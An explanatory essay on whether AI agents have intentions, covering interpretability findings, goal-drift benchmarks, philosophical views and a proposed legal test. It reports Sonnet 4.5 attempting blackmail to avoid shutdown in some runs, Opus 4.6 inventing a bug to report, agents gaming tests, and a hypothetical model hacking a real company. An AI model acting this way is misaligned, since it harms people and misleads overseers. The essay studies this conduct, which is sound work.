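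Much of what a model does bypasses this memory. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in this memory, a model that had read a Spanish passage said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. So a model can use information to write without using the state that lets it report that information.

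Sonnet 4.5 read emails in which an executive was having an affair and planning to shut the model down. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but when the researchers removed components such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the words in the lens as signs of strategic thinking. But "blackmail" would occur to most people who read those emails, including those who would never consider blackmailing anyone. Nanda adds that removing "fake" may just stop the model from writing that the situation is a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. A case from Opus 4.6 is better evidence. The model had failed to find a real bug in some software and decided to insert an invented one. The lens showed "fake" as the model wrote "add", before its text had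 mentioned any deception.

The study's title comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many brain processes can use. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark. They see close parallels with the human workspace in how the model can report these states, use them for many purposes, and do routine work without them. But they also point out that the human workspace depends on brain activity that circulates and can sustain itself, whereas a model computes only in response to text and has no body or lasting memory of its conversations.

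Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study AI consciousness, are more reserved in the same collection. They think the evidence for a privileged set of states is strong, but they aren't yet convinced that the states form a single connected stream. Some may be used for arithmetic and others for writing, with little influence on one another. Whether the states are connected matters for plans, because an agent that intends to do two incompatible things can notice the conflict only if the two intentions can interact.

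### Keeping a goal over a long task

A language model writes the second line of a couplet in a few seconds, but Holloran's overnight agent has to keep working on one feature while it reads files, runs tests and handles errors. Researchers have measured this persistence mainly through behavior, by checking whether agents keep to their instructions.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market and then pressured them to pursue a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the context got longer.

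*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), by Achyutha Menon and colleagues, used the same market and found that newer models did better, mostly keeping to their goals even under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of them drifted too. Nobody had changed their instructions, so they seem to have been continuing the behaviour they found in the record. People also do this when they take over a colleague's half-finished project.

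Agents can also fail without taking up another goal. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business over very long periods. Every model had some runs that went wrong, for instance because the model forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up, so running out of space doesn't explain them. The models were from early 2025, and agents have since worked for days at a time.

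When an agent does keep its goal, the simplest explanation is that the goal is written down. The instruction usually stays in the text that the model processes at every step, or in a summary of it, so the model can read it again each time. Two tests of what happens inside models fit this explanation and show little sign of an inner goal that lasts for hours. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest components that their lens could find, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at maths problems if it had to answer straight away, but its performance fell much less if it could write out the steps. In the other test, the model read a list of animals followed by a list of colours, and the animals had largely disappeared from the lens within a few words.

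The woman on her way to the shop may also have a note in her pocket, but if she loses it she will probably still remember that she came out for milk. Researchers could run a similar test on an agent by deleting its instruction halfway through a task and leaving the unfinished work in place. If the agent carried on, it might only have inferred the goal from the half-built feature rather than remembered it.

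## Whether AI systems have intentions or only dispositions

If the overnight agent carries on without its instruction, a sceptic can say that it never intended to build the feature and was only disposed to continue whatever work it found. But some philosophers think that states like intentions are dispositions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker, who defines a desire as a disposition to do whatever would probably achieve the desired thing if one's beliefs were true. One could define intention similarly by adding the dispositions Bratman described, such as looking for means and turning down conflicting options. The woman who intends to buy milk would then also have only dispositions, and the agent would lack an intention only if it lacked some of the kinds of disposition she has.

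So the sceptic has to mean that the agent's dispositions are of some lesser kind.

### Fragility, habit and skill

A glass is fragile because of how its molecules are arranged, and it stays fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, contrast such dispositions with abilities, which a creature acquires by practising and correcting itself and which fade if it stops. For example, a dog will eventually forget how to sit on command if nobody asks it to.

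The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle divided abilities into habits and skills. In a habit, such as tying one's shoelaces, each performance repeats the last. Someone exercising a skill, such as mountaineering, has to adapt to new circumstances and can improve with each performance, so in Ryle's words "the agent is still learning."

Kasirzadeh and McGeer group old-fashioned chess programs, which follow fixed rules, with the glass. Such a program never changes its play, even if an opponent beats it with the same trick every day. AlphaGo, which defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned partly by trial and error, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer grant it abilities more like an agent's. They call these abilities "blended" because the human division between habit and skill doesn't fit them neatly.

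Language models are an awkward mixture too. They acquire their abilities through feedback and use them very flexibly, but most people use a model only after its developers have stopped adjusting its parameters. At that point it is like the glass, in that its abilities don't fade when nobody uses it and what it picks up in one conversation doesn't change its parameters for the next.

It is hard to see why an agent's failure to learn from what it does should rule out intentions. A pianist who cannot form new memories after a brain injury may never improve with practice, but she can still intend to finish the sonata. Flexibility seems more important than such learning. A sceptic who says that AI systems have only dispositions may mean that their behaviour is as stereotyped as a habit, which is difficult to maintain about agents that write and repair software for days. If the sceptic means instead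 that nothing in the agent represents an end and settles on it, we have to examine the agent's internal workings.

### Five marks of intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams does this in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, and his abstract, on PhilPeople's page *Iwan Williams*, calls the result mixed. He takes five features that philosophers have associated with intentions, without claiming that they define intention, and looks for them in two kinds of internal state. One kind is the function vectors that make a model carry out a task such as giving opposites. The other is "output features", such as the component for "rabbit" that led a model to write toward that word. He explained the five marks in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's episode *Iwan Williams*:

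- **Directing behaviour.** An intention works like Anscombe's shopping list, whereas a belief works like her inventory.
- **Reach into the future.** One can intend to click one's fingers now or to retire at 65.
- **Abstraction.** A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, but someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves almost everything open.
- **Commitment.** An intention settles what to do and resists reconsideration, as Bratman argued.
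- **Planning.** Also following Bratman, an intention prompts a search for means and rules out whatever would clash.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) summarises the verdicts, which fit what Williams said in the interview.

| Mark | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directing behaviour | Plausibly, in some models | Plausibly, in some models |
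| Reach | At least ten tokens ahead | At least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | Yes | Yes |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | Little evidence | Fairly good evidence |

The first verdict is limited to "in some models" because having an effect is different from having a function. A heart makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood. In pre-training, a model only predicts the next token of text that people have already written. A state that anticipates "rabbit" might survive this training because it improves the predictions, and its effect on what the model later writes might be a side effect. In other kinds of training, the model generates text itself, and its states can survive because of what they make it write. So Williams thinks the answer may depend on how developers trained the model.

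Commitment is the mark of intention for which the evidence is weakest. Before the model began its second line, components for "habit" and "grab it" were active along with the one for "rabbit", and all of them influenced what it wrote. A random draw, weighted by the model's probabilities, usually picks the word at the end of the line, so the model might write "rabbit" only seven times out of ten. A woman can want to spend the same fortnight in Denmark, Thailand and the United States, but she makes a mistake if she intends to spend it in all three. The model's components are more like her wants than like intentions.

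Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B that affects how they carry out Plan A. A man who intends to drive to work may leave early enough to catch the train if the car won't start. This shows that an alternative can influence what someone does without undermining their commitment. But the man has settled on driving, with the train only as a fallback. In the couplet, researchers have found nothing that marks "rabbit" as the choice and "habit" as the fallback, except that the model is more likely to write "rabbit".

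An agent may instead settle what to do in the text it writes. If it writes "next I will fix the failing test", it reads that sentence again at every later step, which makes other courses of action less likely. A man who can't decide between two dates for a party may settle the matter in the same way, by writing one in his diary. If agents make their commitments in writing, an agent could be committed even if Williams is right about the components. But an agent that would just as readily follow a plan someone else had slipped into its notes isn't obviously committed to its own.

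### Knowing the board without trying to win

Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that the models do represent the world. One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Using a probe, the researchers could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In one test they left out of the training data all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games just as well, so it can't simply have memorised games.

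This model's training rewarded it only for continuing games, not for winning them. It can keep track of the board and play legal moves without trying to win or to achieve anything else. Evidence that a model represents its situation is therefore not by itself evidence that it has ends.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the second question is open. Coding agents, which often write out a plan and revise it as they go, are the best evidence for stable dispositions to act. But a small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to a single end.

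One suggested reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poem another agent was writing yesterday. Another is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to reach it. The second reply is too easy to defend, because almost any answer would please some user. To test it, we would have to say beforehand which answers would count against it. The first reply is better, but it only explains changes between conversations. If an irrelevant remark halfway through a task makes the agent abandon its end, dividing it into more agents won't restore that end.

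### Whether the best explanation is enough

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would have settled the matter by asking how we can best predict the system. Taking the intentional stance toward something means treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly on them. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. Holloran can predict in the evening that the feature will be there in the morning, without knowing anything about the model's parameters, so his agent appears to qualify. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post defending this approach to language models, points out that we can treat a hammer as an agent too but learn nothing new by doing so, which is why a hammer doesn't qualify.

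List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals as evidence that the system really is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. He adds that an explanation of the underlying algorithm needn't compete with one that mentions goals. We can describe a voter's neurons and still need her preferences to explain why she voted as she did.

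The best-known objection to Dennett's definition comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Programmers have stored a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour, and the machine prints the one that matches what has been typed so far. We could predict its replies by treating it as a clever person with plans and opinions, but all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

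Nobody could build such a machine. With only ten sensible continuations at each token, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For the same reason, a language model can't be a look-up table of this kind. But the objection doesn't depend on building the machine. If two systems could behave identically and only one of them had intentions, then whether a system has intentions depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, which Dennett's definition leaves out.

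List can say that the table is a case where the evidence misleads. He also holds that we should call something an agent only if doing so explains it clearly better than the alternatives. This rule excludes the table, because "it looks up the entry" explains it perfectly well. List uses the rule to exclude thermostats and chess computers too, but his treatment of chess is less convincing. His alternative explanation is a function that maps each board position to the next. No one could write this function out position by position. The short way to specify it is to say that the program makes the move it rates highest, which again attributes a goal to the program, as List partly concedes in a footnote.

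Friedman and Duede also start from behaviour, though they don't think it settles everything. They borrow an example from neuroscience: someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. Similarly, we won't know what to look for inside a model until we have seen what it does in varied circumstances. A lawyer may assume for a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. To find out whether she believes it or only assumes it, we would see whether she relied on his innocence when the stakes were different. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe could draw this distinction. With a model, researchers can vary the training, standing instructions, prompt, tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

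We could use this method to learn what Holloran's agent is after. Suppose it finds a way to make the tests pass without building the feature. If it takes the shortcut and stops, its end was passing the tests, whatever Holloran asked for. The main difficulty, which Friedman and Duede acknowledge, is that a model may detect that it is in an experiment and behave differently. More experiments like this wouldn't solve that problem, but looking inside the model might.

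### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models are agents we can hold responsible. Keshet argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself, which requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person does when they think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't. Keshet thinks a model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading, and that drawing one of several likely words at random is not choosing it.

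Keshet is surely right that a random draw isn't a choice. But the draw isn't essential to a language model, because developers can have the model pick the most likely token every time. Whether the model has an intention therefore doesn't depend on the draw. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pre-training. But in reinforcement learning, a model usually samples its own replies and trainers reward the better ones, so it learns from the results of what it does as well as from patterns in what people have written.

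The claim about meaning is harder to assess. Heyes and Dickinson asked how we could know that a state is about anything for a bee unless it leads the bee to act sensibly. Responding to a similar suggestion, Keshet says that the right functional organisation isn't enough to make a state meaningful to its owner. But Keshet stays neutral about what intrinsic meaning depends on, which leaves open what else we should look for in a model or a bee.

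Language models might have intentions even if they aren't responsible for anything. We don't hold a dog morally responsible for chasing a ball, but the dog may well intend to catch it. Keshet's best example is still a problem for anyone who thinks models have lasting commitments. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either view as its own.

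### Ends that come from someone else

Another view is that an AI system is directed at an end, but the direction comes from people. List discusses Sven Nyholm's view that robots act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a similar claim about meaning, arguing that a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true ones. On this view, Holloran and the model's developers direct the overnight agent as the archer directs Aquinas's arrow.

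The comparison with an arrow fits the agent's end much better than its means. An archer gives the arrow its whole path, but Holloran only tells the agent what he wants before going to bed. The agent then finds the relevant files, chooses an approach, and tries another if the first one fails. Aquinas thought that directing something to an end requires relating one thing to another, and the agent seems to do at least some of that. It is more like a mason following an architect's orders, who can intend to build a wall even though the wall was the architect's idea.

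One difference is that the mason has ends of his own. He works for his wages, and he may refuse to build a wall that he thinks will fall on someone. An agent may also refuse some requests, but its developers trained it to do so. That training explains where its ends came from, but it doesn't show that they aren't its own, since evolution and upbringing explain many of ours. It would matter more if the agent had nothing to weigh against an instruction, because then it would be hard to say what it meant for the agent to adopt the instruction as its own end.

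### Saying without wanting

Hardly anyone doubts that a cat stalking a bird wants the bird, even though the cat can't say what it is doing. An AI agent can say what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, but people disagree about whether it wants anything and whether anything is good for it.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have desires, using a list of marks of desire that Friedman and Duede discuss. Someone who desires a thing tends to do what they think will bring it about, notice information that bears on it, believe it is good, and feel pleasure when it seems to happen. Creatures also tend to desire what they need to survive. By this list, a system needs only enough of these features to have desires. A coding agent plausibly does what will get the tests to pass, and it picks out the error message that matters from hundreds of lines. There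 is much less reason to think it enjoys seeing them pass, and it doesn't need working software to survive, as a cat needs food.

If intending requires an appetite, the agent probably has no intentions. But the patient who eats his revolting porridge has no appetite for it, and he eats it intentionally. One could answer that he wants to get better, and that the agent has no such want. So we have to decide whether an end can guide a system, leading it to look for means and rule out alternatives, without depending on anything the system feels or needs. Bratman's description of what intentions do doesn't mention feelings, though he was describing creatures that have them.

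The agent's statements don't settle whether it has an intention. Suppose it writes, "I am going to rewrite the login page." This could express an intention, predict what the agent will do, or belong to a part it is playing. When the student says he is going to fail an exam, we can ask why to find out whether he is expressing an intention or making a prediction. If we ask the agent why, it will give a reason, such as that the old page is insecure. But it learned to write from people who give reasons for what they do, so we would expect this answer on any of the three readings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a made-up account.

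It would be useful to see how an AI agent responds when its actions don't match what it said it would do. For example, an agent might say it will edit the login page but start editing the payment page. If it notices the mistake and goes back to the login page, it treats its statement as a standard for its actions, like Anscombe's shopping list. If it says instead that it was evidently going to edit the payment page, it treats the statement as a prediction that turned out false.

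Role-play is harder to rule out. To continue a story well, a model has to keep track of what the characters intend, and those represented intentions affect what it writes. A novelist can represent a murderer's intention without having it, and perhaps a model that writes "I am going to rewrite the login page" represents a helpful programmer's intentions in the same way. But novelists and actors have intentions of their own, such as to finish the chapter or to move the audience. If a model only plays parts, we can still ask what is playing them and whether it intends to. And if the model has tools, playing the programmer can result in the login page actually being rewritten.

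Some philosophers think the agent's sentence has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kinds. The Stoics said something similar about parrots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument assumes that models lack these intentions, so it can't be used to show that they do. Williams and five colleagues reject a comparable premise in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, listed on PhilPeople. They distinguish three kinds of intention an artist might need and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

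### Purpose and recklessness

Lawyers can't always wait to find out whether AI systems have intentions. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose judging AI systems by how far they *function* like someone with intentions, without attributing consciousness or legal personhood to them. (They use "intentionality" to mean intending, not aboutness.) Their reason is that when a harm results from a long chain of steps that an agent chose, the developer may not have had the state of mind that the law requires, the user may have been too far removed, and the agent can't be liable.

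They would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and take the average:

FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) puts systems that score below 1 at level 0 and those that score 3.6 or more at level 4, the highest. An imaginary system that drafts contracts, revises clauses unprompted and suggests negotiating positions is estimated to score about 3, or level 3. A lawyer might then have to approve its important clauses. Developers could also lower the score, for example by giving the system less memory so that it can't pursue a goal for as long.

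The test is still a proposal, and the average score can hide the most important differences between systems. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2, and so would one that scored 4 on foresight and 3 on everything else. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend looking at the separate scores when deciding on safeguards. This is especially important for the first system, because it would pursue its goals energetically without considering the consequences.

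Courts usually ask the narrower question of what someone intended in doing a particular thing. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, distinguishes several states of mind. Roughly, a person causes a result purposely if they are trying to bring it about, and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will happen. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a serious and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. One of Bratman's two bombers kills the children purposely, and the other kills them knowingly.

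An imagined case shows how these distinctions might apply to AI. Suppose a company tests how well a model can hack, and tells it that everything it can reach is a simulation. But someone has set up the test wrongly, leaving the model connected to the internet, and it breaks into another company's computers. Along the way it finds signs that the target is real, such as that morning's emails between staff, but it carries on.

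If the model has intentions at all, it intended to break into the computers, but it doesn't follow that it intended to break into real computers belonging to someone else. Similarly, Anscombe's bird intended to land on the twig, but not in the lime smeared on it. The important difference is that the model had evidence that the computers were real and belonged to someone else, while the bird had no evidence of the lime.

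We can separate the possibilities by asking what the model would have done if it had known more. If it had been trying to harm a real company, learning that the target was simulated should have made it stop or look elsewhere. If it didn't care whether the target was real, it should have carried on even when it was certain the target was real. A reckless model might carry on while the signs were mixed and stop once they clearly showed that the target was real. To distinguish recklessness from negligence, we need to know whether the model registered the signs at the time, which what it wrote as it worked might show. However, the law uses the word "consciously", which a functional test would have to replace with something like "represented the risk and went ahead".

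Investigators can return the model to the moment before the break-in, change one sentence to tell it that the target is real, and run it again many times, which they can never do with a human defendant. But the new sentence may make the model suspect a test, and if it then stops, it may be because it thinks someone is watching.
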